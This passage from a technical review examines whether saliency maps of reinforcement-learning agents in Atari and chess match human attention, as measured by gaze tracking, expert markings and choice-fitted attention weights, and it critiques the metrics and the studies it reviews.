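The paper's text describes the last method as "marginally better" than no map, but the table shows it as worse by 32 percentage points. The table may contain a misprint, because the introduction states that SARFA improves accuracy by nearly 25% over existing approaches, which would fit a figure of about 58% for the last method. However, players with the last method's maps were also the slowest, which fits the low figure in the table. This discrepancy does not affect the comparison between SARFA and no map, but the paper gives no significance test for that comparison and does not say how many answers each percentage is based on.

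If the improvement is real, it shows that SARFA maps are good hints, but not that the players understood Stockfish. A SARFA map explains the move the engine chose, and when the engine has found the solution, the map marks the pieces that make it work. A strong player who knew nothing about the engine could give the same help by circling those pieces. Gyevnar and Towers classify this as a task-completion study and note that people can complete a task without any explanation.

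An accurate map could even score badly on this measure. Suppose an engine finds the right move for a strange reason, such as a habit of moving bishops towards the edge of the board. A map that showed this reason would be a poor hint for the player. A map that marked the pieces in the textbook tactic would be more helpful, even though it would misrepresent how the engine chose the move.

Puri and colleagues could build a useful control from their existing data, since three experts marked the important pieces in 100 other puzzles. If players did as well with the experts' markings as with SARFA maps, the benefit would not depend on information about the engine. To test whether players understand the engine, one could instead move a piece and ask them whether the engine would still choose the same move.

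### Identifying an agent's goal

Towers and colleagues tested SARFA again, this time on whether it helps people identify an agent's goal. They trained Ms. Pac-Man agents with four different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. Each of 100 participants saw situations from the game with an explanation of the agent's decision, and picked the agent's goal from the four. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

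| Explanation | Correct goals | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Video of the agent playing on from a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| SARFA map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

With SARFA maps, people did no better than guessing, yet they were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers, only 24% of which were right. Ratings of understanding were also a poor guide to accuracy. People thought they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, even though the video led to nearly twice as many correct answers.

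This was a hard test for SARFA because it explains a single action, and an agent's goal may only become apparent over many actions. The video had an advantage because it showed what the agent did next. Several participants also found the survey or the explanations confusing. But people use saliency maps to draw conclusions about an agent's strategy, and these results suggest that they should not draw them from a map of a single frame.

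Other recent studies do little to strengthen the case for saliency maps, mostly because they test something else. Qian and colleagues give people a simpler model that imitates the agent, such as a decision tree, and ask them to work out the agent's action from it and rate how much they trust it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which 37 people received explanations of an agent's failures and 33 did not. Towers and colleagues' study had no such control group. *CausalXRL* (2026), which explains agents with diagrams of causes and effects, reports high ratings for statements such as "I can anticipate the agents' next moves". Given the earlier results on goals, such ratings are weak evidence that people can actually predict those moves.

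The closest recent test of salience-like scores was done outside reinforcement learning. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared feature importance scores, two kinds of counterfactual explanation, and no explanation. Counterfactual explanations describe how the input would have to change for the model's output to change. Only counterfactuals that gave a range of values, instead of a single value, significantly improved both understanding and trust.

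People's errors with SARFA maps were systematic. For each of the four goals, the most common answer was wrong. When the agent was trying to lose a life, for example, the most common answer was that it was trying to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that people work backwards from the highlighted features to the goal that would make those features important to a person. This works only if the agent and the person rely on the same features when they pursue the same goal.

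## Measuring what people attend to while they play

To find out whether an agent and a person rely on the same features, researchers have to measure the person too. They record where players look, ask experts which features matter, or fit models to people's choices. They use these methods because a person shown the same frame again would remember the first attempt, whereas a network can be rerun on the frame with the ball blurred and its outputs compared.

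### Eyes and attention

People see fine detail with only a small central part of the retina, so they move their eyes in quick jumps and rest briefly on one spot after another. Each rest is called a fixation. Overt attention is attention to what the eyes are pointed at. Covert attention is attention to anything else, such as a ghost at the edge of vision or the remembered number of lives left.

Psychologists also classify attention by what directs it. In bottom-up attention, an object draws the eyes because it stands out from its surroundings, as a flashing object can. A player who looks for the next enemy because the game requires it is using top-down attention.

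An eye tracker records only the direction of gaze. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* that Atari players rarely look at things that matter only in the long run, because they can remember them and check them now and then. Players also rarely look at their own character, although they could hardly steer it without knowing where it is. In a virtual-reality ball game that Guo and colleagues cite, players moved their eyes to where the ball was going to be. The tracker then records a look at an empty patch of screen, which a blur-based saliency map could not mark.

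Guo and colleagues treat any feature a player looks at as important, while accepting that a feature can be important without being looked at. The first claim seems slightly too strong, because a player may check an enemy, find that it is too far away to matter, and make the same move as before.

### Atari-HEAD

Many studies of gaze in Atari games use the recordings from *Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019), which cover four amateur players on 20 games, for 117 hours in total. The data include almost 8 million actions and 329 million gaze positions. The eye tracker took 1,000 measurements a second, with an average error of about half a centimetre on a screen 65 centimetres wide.

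Atari games normally run at 60 frames per second. In Atari-HEAD the game stops at every frame until the player presses a key, and it runs at 20 frames per second while the player holds a key down. Zhang and colleagues call this semi-frame-by-frame play. They had three main reasons for it:

- People take 250 to 300 milliseconds to react, so at full speed the action recorded with a frame is often a response to a much earlier one. In a Breakout example, the player moved the paddle 17 frames after the situation that called for it and lost the ball.
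- At full speed, players miss things. In Freeway, a game about a chicken crossing a road, one player was watching a red car when a pink one hit the chicken 205 milliseconds later.
- Some situations take several fixations to understand. A simple frame of Frostbite took one fixation and 217 milliseconds, and a complicated one took a series of fixations and 1,158 milliseconds.

The slower pace helped the players score much higher. They averaged 440 points on Breakout in 15-minute sessions, compared with about 32 for players in an earlier, widely cited study. In eight games, they came close to the world record or beat it.

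The game can't have stopped very often, though. The totals give an average of 53 milliseconds per frame, compared with 50 for continuous play at 20 frames per second, so the players evidently held keys down most of the time. A normal reaction still takes five or six frames at that speed, so the design probably only reduces the mismatch between actions and frames, although Zhang and colleagues state that it matches every action to its frame.

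Slowing the game also changes what the tracker picks up. Players have time to look directly at things they would otherwise have seen from the corner of the eye or not at all. The recordings therefore probably show more of the players' attention than full-speed recordings would, but they show careful play.

*GABRIL* (2025) reports weak results from agents trained to imitate the Atari-HEAD players and suggests that the players may not have been good enough. The researchers then recorded their own dataset, with 15 games and about 19 hours of play. However, the high scores in Atari-HEAD make poor play an unlikely explanation. As Zhang and colleagues mention, imitators often fail because small errors take them into situations that the players never encountered.

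### Predicting gaze on frames that nobody saw

Guo and colleagues' agents made many more mistakes than the human players and never reached the late stages of the games, so many of their frames have no recorded human gaze. *CR-Eyes* (2026), which models how people sample the screen with their eyes, had the same problem because its agent's games did not match the recorded ones. In both cases, the researchers trained a network on Atari-HEAD to predict where a person would look.

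Zhang and colleagues train a separate network for each game to predict a gaze map, which is a probability distribution over the screen. They make the target maps by replacing each recorded gaze position with a Gaussian whose standard deviation is one degree of visual angle. The network receives four consecutive greyscale frames. Three convolutional layers reduce them to a coarse grid of features, and three deconvolutional layers expand the grid into a map that gives each pixel a probability. Training minimises the KL divergence between the predicted and recorded maps. Each network is trained on 80% of its game's data and tested on the rest.

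The table compares the networks with two simpler predictors, averaged over the 20 games. AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a pixel people looked at above one they did not, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Predictor | AUC | Correlation with the recorded gaze map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaze network | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| Movement since the previous frame | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| How much a spot stands out from its surroundings | 0.50 | −0.01 |

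The last row shows a classic model of bottom-up attention, which does no better than guessing overall and worse in 11 of the 20 games. The task evidently directs players' eyes far more than visual contrast does. Movement predicts gaze better, but this doesn't show that movement itself attracts the eyes, because most of what moves in these games also matters to the player.

The network's AUC overstates how well it predicts gaze. Players look at a small part of the screen at any moment, so a network can score highly just by ruling out the rest. The correlation of 0.58 is a more realistic measure. It would have been useful to compare the network with a fixed map of where people look on average in each game. Such a map might score well on Enduro, the network's best game (AUC 0.988), if players mostly watch the road ahead. It would probably score worse on Ms. Pac-Man, the network's worst (0.945).

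A more serious problem is that all these figures come from frames of skilled human play. Guo and colleagues report almost the same accuracy for six games (AUC 0.968), also on held-out human recordings. The network is most needed on frames where an agent's mistakes have put it in a position that good players avoid, but nobody has measured its accuracy there. Researchers could do so by letting people take over from the agent at those points and tracking their eyes.

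### Pieces that chess experts mark

Another approach is to ask people what matters. Puri and colleagues used 100 chess puzzles, each with a single correct move, and had three experts rated above 2200 mark the pieces that were important for playing that move. A piece counted as important if at least two of the experts marked it.

The researchers then tested how well three saliency methods separated the marked pieces from everything else. SARFA had an AUC of 0.92 and beat the methods of Greydanus and colleagues and Iyer and colleagues, for which the text gives no figures. SARFA's AUC stayed at 0.92 when the researchers removed a random piece the experts had left unmarked.

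The AUC of 0.92 may be partly due to empty squares. The methods score squares, and empty ones can't be salient. Suppose that a position has 20 pieces, four of them marked, and that a method ranks a marked piece above an unmarked one only 75% of the time. If the 44 empty squares count as correctly ranked below the marked pieces, the AUC is (16 × 0.75 + 44) / 60 = 0.93. Puri and colleagues do not state whether they counted empty squares. Counting them would raise the scores of all three methods, so SARFA's lead over the others is more informative than the 0.92.

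The marks record the expert's judgement about the puzzle, which can differ from what the expert used to solve it. A strong player might find the move by recognising a pawn structure and still mark the bishop and the knight, because those pieces make the move work.

### Attention inferred from choices

Psychologists can also estimate attention from choices alone. Niv, Daniel and colleagues (2015) used the Dimensions Task in *Reinforcement Learning in Multidimensional Environments Relies on Attention Mechanisms*. In this task, a person repeatedly picks one of three stimuli that differ in dimensions such as colour, shape and texture. Only one dimension affects the reward in each game. Choosing the stimulus with that dimension's target feature, such as red, earns a point 75% of the time, while choosing either of the others earns one 25% of the time. The person has to discover the target by trial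 and error.

Radulescu, Daniel and Niv (2016), in *The effects of aging on the interaction between reinforcement learning and attention*, fitted a model in which each feature $f$ has a weight $W(f)$, and a stimulus is worth the sum of its three weights, $V$. After a reward $R$ (1 or 0), the weights change as follows:

$$W(f) \leftarrow W(f) + \eta\,(R - V) \quad \text{for features of the chosen stimulus}$$

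$$W(f) \leftarrow (1-d)\,W(f) \quad \text{for all other features}$$

The learning rate is $\eta$, and the decay rate $d$ controls how much the weights of features missing from the current choice shrink. Suppose that $\eta$ is 0.3 and someone picks a red square with dots, then a red circle with stripes, and wins both times. Red ends with a weight of 0.51. Without decay, the square and the dots each keep the 0.30 they gained on the first trial. If $d$ is 1, they fall to zero and only red keeps its gain from the first trial, as though the person had been attending to colour.

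The model with decay predicted choices better than one that treats all dimensions equally, both in 27 younger adults and in 27 older ones. The median decay rate was 0.42 for the younger group and 0.52 for the older, which suggests that older people attend more narrowly, though faster decay could also reflect forgetting. Decay rates were not significantly related to scores on a memory test, but Radulescu and colleagues accept that they can't rule out forgetting.

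Leong, Radulescu and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Interaction between Reinforcement Learning and Attention in Multidimensional Environments*, measured attention independently of choices. Their 25 participants chose between combinations of a face, a landmark and a tool while in a brain scanner. An eye tracker measured the share of time each person spent looking at faces, landmarks and tools, and the scans showed how strongly the brain responded to each. The two measures correlated at only 0.34. Their product predicted choices better than either did alone, so gaze missed something related to what people chose.

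The researchers used this product as a set of attention weights $\phi_f$ and tested where the weights have an effect. In the notation of Bramlage and Cortese (2021), in *Generalized attention-weighted reinforcement learning*, the full model is

$$V = \sum_f \phi_f v_f, \qquad v_f \leftarrow v_f + \alpha\,\phi_f\,(r - V)$$

where $v_f$ is the learned value of a feature, $r$ is the reward and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Attention enters twice, first when the person values a stimulus and again when they learn from the result. If a person gives tools a weight of 0.8 and the other dimensions 0.1 each, the tool counts eight times as much in the choice and takes eight times as large a share of the learning. This model fitted best for 21 of the 25 people. It beat versions in which attention affected only choice, only learning, or neither.

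*Contributions of Attention to Learning in Multidimensional Reward Environments* reaches a different conclusion. In that experiment, reward depended on a feature and on a combination of features, and the researchers inferred attention from choices. In the best model, attention sped up learning, but letting it affect choice directly did not improve the fit. The disagreement may be due to differences in the tasks or in the method. At the moment of choice, only the product $\phi_f v_f$ affects the decision, so choices alone can hardly separate a strongly attended feature from a highly valued one.

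People's attention also depends on what they have learned. In *Reward-sensitive attention dynamics during human reinforcement learning*, Radulescu, Leong and Niv found that gaze was best predicted by a model in which people attend to the dimension whose best feature has the highest learned value. This model did better than a simpler one based on recent rewards, but its advantage was not significant when they used brain scans instead of gaze.

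### Which measure is closest to salience?

| Measure | What it captures | What it can miss | What it can wrongly include |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaze | Where the eyes went | Things remembered or seen at the edge of vision | Things that people looked at but that did not affect the move |
| Expert marks | What people judge relevant | Cues that experts use without noticing | Pieces that justify the move but did not prompt it |
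| Weights fitted to choices | What predicts the choices | Anything the model leaves out | Features that merely accompany the real cause |

Weights fitted to choices are the closest human equivalent of an agent's salience scores, because the choice is the person's output. But salience should be compared with the weight multiplied by the difference in value between the options, not with the weight alone. If someone attends only to tools but values all three tools equally, tools have no effect on which stimulus they pick. Using the product also makes it less of a problem that weights and values are hard to separate when fitting them to choices.

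Gaze is a more indirect measure, but it is clearly related to what people do. Zhang and colleagues gave a network trained to imitate players the predicted gaze map as well as the frame. The network then predicted players' actions about 7% more accurately on average, and its game scores rose by 115%. Some of that benefit could arise because players look where they have already decided to go.

Fitting weights requires a short list of features, which an Atari frame doesn't provide. *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tries to avoid this requirement in six Atari games. It trains an attention network using a second network that predicts players' actions, and trains a separate gaze predictor for comparison. *Estimating Central, Peripheral, and Temporal Visual Contributions to Human Decision Making* (2026) predicts actions from inputs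 that include or omit peripheral vision, gaze and past frames. Both methods learn from recorded play, so they can't distinguish features that move together, such as the ball and the opponent's paddle in Pong.

Changing the game and observing how people's choices change would avoid this problem. The experiment in which people played altered Atari games partly did this, but it measured their scores rather than the effect of one feature on one decision.

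## Comparing agents' saliency maps with human gaze

To compare an agent's saliency map with a human gaze map of the same frame, researchers divide each map by its total to get a distribution over pixels, then measure how similar the two distributions are. Guo and colleagues did this for six Atari games and found that agents' maps become more like human gaze maps as the agents learn. Their study is still the main evidence for that claim, although some of its numbers are easy to misread.

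### Correlation and KL divergence

Let $P_i$ be the agent's share at pixel $i$ and $Q_i$ the human share, with means $\bar P$ and $\bar Q$. Guo and colleagues use two measures:

$$\text{CC} = \frac{\sum_i (P_i - \bar P)(Q_i - \bar Q)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (P_i - \bar P)^2 \, \sum_i (Q_i - \bar Q)^2}}, \qquad \text{KL} = \sum_i Q_i \ln \frac{Q_i}{P_i}$$

The correlation coefficient (CC) runs from −1 to 1, and it is 0 when the maps have no linear relation. The KL divergence is 0 for identical maps and has no upper limit, so lower values mean more similar maps. (In practice, the formula includes a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.) Here are some invented maps of a screen with only four cells:

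| Map | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | CC with human map | KL from human map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Agent B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.58 | 1.08 |
| Even map | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | undefined | 0.45 |
| Narrow map | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.46 |

Agent A's saliency map highlights the cell where people look most and one other. Agent B's map highlights two cells where people rarely look and gives little salience to the one where they look most. That cell adds 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.1) = 1.36 to B's KL divergence, and the two cells with too much salience subtract a little.

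CC penalises extra regions and missed regions equally. Because people can attend to things without looking at them, Guo and colleagues also wanted a measure that penalises an agent only for missing what people look at, and they chose KL. But extra regions still raise KL, because the shares must add up to one. Suppose agent A's raw scores were 4, 4, 1 and 1. Changing the second score from 4 to 1 would raise the first cell's share from 0.40 to 0.57 and lower KL from 0.25 to 0.04, even though the agent reacts to the first cell as before.

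KL also tends to give better scores to maps that are more spread out. The narrow map peaks in the right place and correlates perfectly with the human map, yet its KL is no better than that of the even map, which highlights no location. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, found the same with real gaze. They recorded 39 people looking at photographs and used each person's gaze map to predict where the others looked. These maps had an average KL of 6.19, far worse than the 2.09 of a completely even map, because they were close to zero in many places where other people looked. CC ranked the two more sensibly, with 0.53 for one person's gaze and 0 for the even map. If only KL improves, the agent's map may simply have become more spread out.

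### Maps before and after training

Guo and colleagues used PPO to train 540 agents on Breakout, Freeway, Frostbite, Ms. Pac-Man, Montezuma's Revenge and Seaquest, with five random seeds per condition. For each game they took 100 frames from a trained agent's play, made saliency maps with the blur method, and predicted human gaze with networks trained on Zhang and colleagues' Atari-HEAD recordings. Agents that differed only in their seed had very similar maps (an average CC of 0.924), so the researchers averaged the maps across the five seeds.

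The mean CC between the agents' maps and the human maps rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 after it. The frames were the same at every stage, so the rise must come from changes in the networks' weights. The researchers also made two kinds of control map, one showing movement since the previous frame and the other showing spots that stand out by colour, brightness or orientation. After training, the agents' maps were closer to the human maps than to either control.

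The untrained networks' saliency maps already had more than half the CC with human gaze that they reached after training. This is probably because blurring an empty patch changes nothing, so even a random network's map marks objects, which people also look at.

An average CC of 0.320 is not high. For Bylinskii and colleagues' photographs, a blob in the centre of the picture had a CC of 0.38 with people's gaze, and a gaze map from a different photograph had a CC of 0.20. These figures are only a rough guide to Atari, since people who look freely at photographs tend to look towards the centre. But Guo and colleagues report no equivalent baseline for their games, such as the average gaze map over all frames, so some of the 0.320 may reflect where the action usually is in each game rather than what was happening in a particular frame.

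The gaze networks are another source of doubt. On held-out recordings, their predictions had a mean CC of 0.562 with real gaze, ranging from 0.447 for Montezuma's Revenge to 0.666 for Ms. Pac-Man. An agent whose map matched the network's prediction exactly would score 1, so 0.562 is not a ceiling on the agents' scores, and it would be wrong to conclude that they got 57% of the way to the maximum.

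The problem is that agreement with the network is not the same as agreement with people. Suppose that on one frame the agent's map has a CC of 0.320 with the prediction, and the prediction has a CC of 0.562 with real gaze. The agent's CC with real gaze could then be anything from −0.60 to 0.96. Two assumptions give narrower answers:

- If the part of people's gaze that the network fails to predict is unrelated to the agent's map, the CC with real gaze is 0.320 × 0.562 = 0.18.
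- If the network's errors are unrelated to the agent's map, it is 0.320 / 0.562 = 0.57.

Neither assumption is obviously right. The score of 0.562 may also underestimate the network, because gaze recorded at a single moment is a noisy target. In the photograph study, where each person had two seconds to look, one person's gaze predicted other people's with a CC of only 0.53.

### Do more human-like agents play better?

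Guo and colleagues compared the similarity between agents' saliency maps and human gaze with game score at ten points in training. The average correlation was 0.813 when similarity was measured with CC and 0.790 with KL. The average correlation with score was 0.404 for similarity to the movement map, measured with CC, and −0.258 for similarity to the map of image features. The averages cover only five games because the agents never learned to score in Montezuma's Revenge.

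The first three columns below show how score correlated with similarity during training in each game. The last column comes from a separate comparison of agents that had finished training.

| Game | Predicted gaze (CC) | Movement map (CC) | Recorded fixations (recall) | Finished agents, predicted gaze (CC) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Freeway | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
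| Frostbite | 0.79 | −0.09 | −0.46 | 0.30 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Seaquest | 0.82 | −0.12 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Mean | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

The correlations in the first column are weak evidence of a link between similarity and skill. Both rise during training, and any two quantities that rise together will be strongly correlated over ten checkpoints, just as the total electricity used for training would correlate with score. Guo and colleagues conclude that small changes in similarity reliably predict changes in performance, but they correlated the levels, not the changes. A more informative test would check whether similarity and score jumped at the same checkpoints, or whether the more human-like of two equally trained agents scored higher.

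Montezuma's Revenge shows that the two can come apart. The agents' maps became more human-like in that game too, without any improvement in score.

The movement control is also less reassuring than its average of 0.404 suggests. In Breakout, Freeway and Ms. Pac-Man, similarity to a movement map tracked the score almost as closely as similarity to human gaze did. The average is low because of Frostbite and Seaquest, where the human maps seem to capture something that movement does not.

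To check that the result was not caused by the gaze networks, Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis on frames from human play with recorded fixations. One of their measures was recall, the share of fixated pixels where the agent's salience was above average. With recall, the mean correlation with score drops to 0.50, and the correlation for Frostbite becomes negative, though with only ten checkpoints it is not significant (p = 0.17). The researchers see this as confirming their main conclusions, which seems fair for Freeway, Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, but not for Frostbite.

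The comparison of finished agents is better evidence, because a shared trend over training can't explain its result. It covers 24 trained models per game, from algorithms including DQN, A2C and two evolutionary methods. The mean correlation between similarity and score was 0.631, and Frostbite was again the exception, with no significant correlation. However, each algorithm supplied three to five of the models, so the 24 points are not independent. An algorithm that learns well may produce both high scores and human-like maps without one causing the other.

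The researchers also cropped the score display out of the frames for this comparison, because agents that estimate Q-values react to it. Cropping it is fairer to those algorithms, but it removes one of the clearest differences between agents and people.

### The discount factor

Guo and colleagues also trained agents with seven values of the discount factor, $\gamma$, between 0.1 and 0.9999. On average, the maps were most human-like at 0.9, below the usual setting of 0.99. Because the researchers set $\gamma$ themselves, they could tell that changing it caused the change in the maps. In one Breakout frame, the map of the agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ highlighted mainly the ball, while the map for 0.9999 highlighted the number of lives left.

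The peak at 0.9 is an average over games that disagree:

| Game | Discount factor with the most human-like maps |
| --- | --- |
| Breakout | 0.9 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.9 |
| Freeway | 0.9 and 0.99 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.99 |
| Frostbite | 0.7 by CC, 0.5 by KL |
| Seaquest | 0.5 |

The result also does not show that people are as short-sighted as an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$. The games ran without frame skipping, so one second of normal play is 60 steps. A reward one second away counts for 55% of its value at $\gamma = 0.99$ but only 0.2% at $\gamma = 0.9$, and people surely plan further ahead than that.

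Guo and colleagues offer a better explanation: gaze maps mostly leave out information that players keep in memory, such as the number of lives. An agent with a high discount factor might therefore rely on the same information as a person and still get a lower similarity score.

A discount factor of 0.9 also raised scores by 15% in Seaquest and 18% in Ms. Pac-Man compared with 0.99. The researchers suggest that a little short-sightedness helps an agent focus on urgent threats. That may be true, but the agents with the most human-like maps in Seaquest had a discount factor of 0.5, so scores in that game do not simply rise with similarity.

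### Sorting an agent's mistakes

Guo and colleagues then used human gaze to diagnose the agents' mistakes. They collected 100 frames per game from just before an agent lost a life, leaving out Freeway, which the agents played almost perfectly. If the agent's saliency map was less like human gaze on these frames than on ordinary ones, they inferred that the agent had overlooked something important ("bad perception"). If the map was more like human gaze, they inferred that the agent had the right information but made a bad decision ("bad policy"). They attributed the mistakes in Montezuma's Revenge and Frostbite to bad perception and those in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest to bad policy. Breakout had examples of both.

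An experiment in *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* casts doubt on this sorting's assumption that human gaze marks what the agent needed. The researchers trained agents that received only the 16% of the encoded image where a gaze network predicted that people had looked in the last three seconds. On a scale where random play scores 0 and ordinary agents score 1, these agents averaged 0.52, while agents that received the 16% most useful for predicting people's moves averaged 1.10. Removing the rest of the image is a harsh test, but the result suggests that gaze leaves out much of what an agent needs.

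The choice of frame also affects what the comparison can show. In a Seaquest example, the agent's saliency map and the gaze network's map both highlight the empty oxygen bar, which Guo and colleagues count as correct perception followed by a bad decision. By then it was too late to surface, so the mistake happened earlier. A map of the last frame does not show whether the agent was responding to the bar while there was still time.

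Frames from just before a lost life also differ from ordinary ones because the ghost about to catch Ms. Pac-Man is right next to her. Each blur is wide enough to affect both, so a map that marks one will mark the other. This alone could raise agreement with human gaze, even if the agent was not reacting to the ghost. If the agent was reacting to it, the map still could not show whether the agent treated the ghost as dangerous.

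The drop in agreement on Montezuma's Revenge could come from the gaze network, which was least accurate on that game even with frames from skilled human play. A more direct test of whether the agent had overlooked the enemy would be to move the enemy and check whether the agent's action changes.

Agents failed more often when their attention diverged from human gaze in Montezuma's Revenge and Frostbite, but the pattern was the opposite in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest. *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* oversimplifies this result by presenting the first pattern as the overall finding.

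### Frames the agents had never reached

Guo and colleagues also took 100 late-game frames per game from human recordings, at scores higher than any the agents had reached. Agreement fell in Frostbite and Montezuma's Revenge, where these frames contain new objects such as a polar bear. In one frame from Montezuma's Revenge, people looked at an unfamiliar fire beacon while the agent's saliency map highlighted a familiar skull. Agreement rose in Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man, where the later stages have more objects that move faster, but no new kinds. In Breakout, CC fell and KL hardly changed, perhaps because the agents still responded to the ball but the bricks were in unfamiliar arrangements.

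New objects are a plausible explanation for the drops, and the researchers rightly ask for controlled experiments. The two sets of frames also differ in who was playing, since one comes from agents and the other from people. If the human maps for both sets came from the gaze networks, the networks were probably more accurate on the human frames, which resemble their training data. A change in agreement could then reflect differences in the accuracy of the human maps as well as the agents' response to new objects. Adding a polar bear to an early frame of Frostbite would separate these two effects.

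### Other comparisons

Beylier and colleagues, who tracked salience through training without using human gaze, describe this study as one of only two earlier studies that analysed agents' saliency maps systematically and quantitatively. Several other studies are relevant to parts of its results, but none repeats the training experiment.

An earlier study by Nikulin and colleagues found no consistent link between an agent's game score and how closely its attention maps matched human gaze. They compared the built-in attention maps of five agent designs, all trained with PPO, with players' recorded fixations in five games. Shuffled AUC, one of their measures, is the chance that a map ranks a fixated pixel above a pixel that players fixated in other frames. A map that marks only the places where players usually look scores 0.5. In Seaquest, the design with the highest game score (2,440 points)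 had a shuffled AUC of 0.45, while a design that scored 1,368 points reached 0.69. The maps show attention weights rather than influence on the agent's output, so these findings don't directly contradict the later results.

The same data show why comparisons need a baseline that accounts for where people usually look. In Enduro, the best-scoring design's salience at fixated pixels was 1.59 standard deviations above its average, but its shuffled AUC was 0.53, close to the chance level of 0.5. Most of the match evidently came from where people generally look in Enduro.

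*Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* includes a similar baseline. In six games, the researchers applied their method to agents' play as well as people's. They measured how much predicted gaze fell in the regions that best predicted each player's moves, compared with random regions of the same size:

| Regions | Predicted gaze relative to random regions |
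| --- | --- |
| Those that predict people's moves | 3.75 times |
| Those that predict the agent's moves | 3.25 times |
| A blob in the centre of the screen | 2.92 times |

The differences between people and agents (p = 0.065) and between people and the central blob (p = 0.159) were not significant. Even regions chosen to predict people's moves matched gaze only a little better than the centre of the screen, so a modest match between an agent and human gaze need not mean that the agent relies on different things than people do. The study supports Guo and colleagues' observation that people attend to fewer regions than agents. In five of the six games, predicting people's moves required a smaller part of the image than predicting the agent's moves.

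*CR-Eyes* compares human gaze with that of an agent that sees only one of 25 patches of the screen at a time, so it has to choose where to look. In the early part of Seaquest, a map of everywhere the agent had looked resembled the human one, and the agent often looked at its own submarine. Yet it averaged 68 points, compared with 156 for non-expert people. It also looked at things in a different order from people and regularly missed approaching enemies. The researchers conclude that saliency maps alone are not enough to evaluate how an agent samples the screen. Their criticism applies most strongly to maps added up over a whole episode. Guo and colleagues used a stricter test, comparing maps frame by frame.

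The closest parallel to the training result comes from outside games. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (Sarch, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer questions about images and name the locations they use as they reason. It measures how well those locations predict human fixations, in bits per fixation above a uniform map. Human gaze data predicted other human gaze data at 1.97 bits, a human ceiling that the Atari study lacks.

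Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, with no gaze data, raised one model's accuracy from 64.2% to 68.8% and its agreement with human gaze from 0.71 to 0.99 bits, which resembles the Atari result. Sarch and colleagues first trained a second model on reasoning that commented on every human fixation. Before reinforcement learning, this model had higher agreement, at 1.04 bits, but an accuracy of only 55.9%. The same reinforcement learning raised its accuracy to 65.3% but left its agreement almost unchanged at 1.03 bits.

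## What agreement with human attention can and cannot show

Guo and colleagues suggest that agents like theirs could serve as models of human gaze, human decisions and brain activity. A close match between saliency maps and gaze maps is a good start for a model of gaze, but a model of decisions needs more. It depends on the argument that if an agent's map agrees with a person's, the two decide for similar reasons. That argument has four premises:

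- Both maps measure the same quantity.
- They cover comparable situations and moments.
- The agent and the person use the shared region in the same way.
- The match is closer than the layout of the screen alone would produce.

Any of these can be false even when the maps agree.

### How maps can agree when reasons differ

A gaze map records where a person looks, while a blur map records how blurring parts of the image changes the network's outputs, which need not change its actions. Suppose that a Pong player watches the ball and moves the paddle to meet it, while blurring the ball lowers all of an agent's outputs by the same amount and so leaves its action probabilities unchanged. Both maps would mark the ball, even though only the person's move depends on it. Measuring changes in the action probabilities instead would reveal this about the agent, but the human map would still show only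 where the person looked.

A match between gaze and salience at one moment can hide an earlier difference. A Breakout player may look at the bricks to decide where to send the ball, then follow the ball down to the paddle to time the hit. Just before the hit, the player is looking at the ball, which is also salient for an agent whose actions never depended on the bricks. The choice of frames can hide differences too. An agent might react to the same enemy as a person when only one is near, but to a different one when three are. If most of the sampled frames show one enemy, the average match will be high.

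Even a perfect match on the right frame does not show what either player does with the information. A parent who is letting a child win at Pong watches the ball as closely as one who is trying to win. The same is true of agents, and the blur score makes this easy to prove. Take the Pong agent from the worked example of a blur score, and swap its outputs for up and down:

| | Original agent | Agent with up and down swapped |
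| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of moving up, towards the ball | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Probability of moving down, away from it | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Changes in the outputs for up, stay and down | −1.00, 0, +0.20 | +0.20, 0, −1.00 |
| Salience of the ball | 0.52 | 0.52 |

One agent returns the ball and the other avoids it, but their scores are equal for every patch of every frame, so any comparison with human gaze gives both the same result. A separate signed score for each action would distinguish them. In a less extreme case, Guo and colleagues' Ms. Pac-Man agent ran into a ghost that both its own map and the predicted gaze map had marked.

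Screen layout can also produce a match with human attention. The clearest example is Guo and colleagues' untrained networks, which had learned no basis for choosing actions but whose saliency maps already had an average correlation of 0.17 with predicted gaze.

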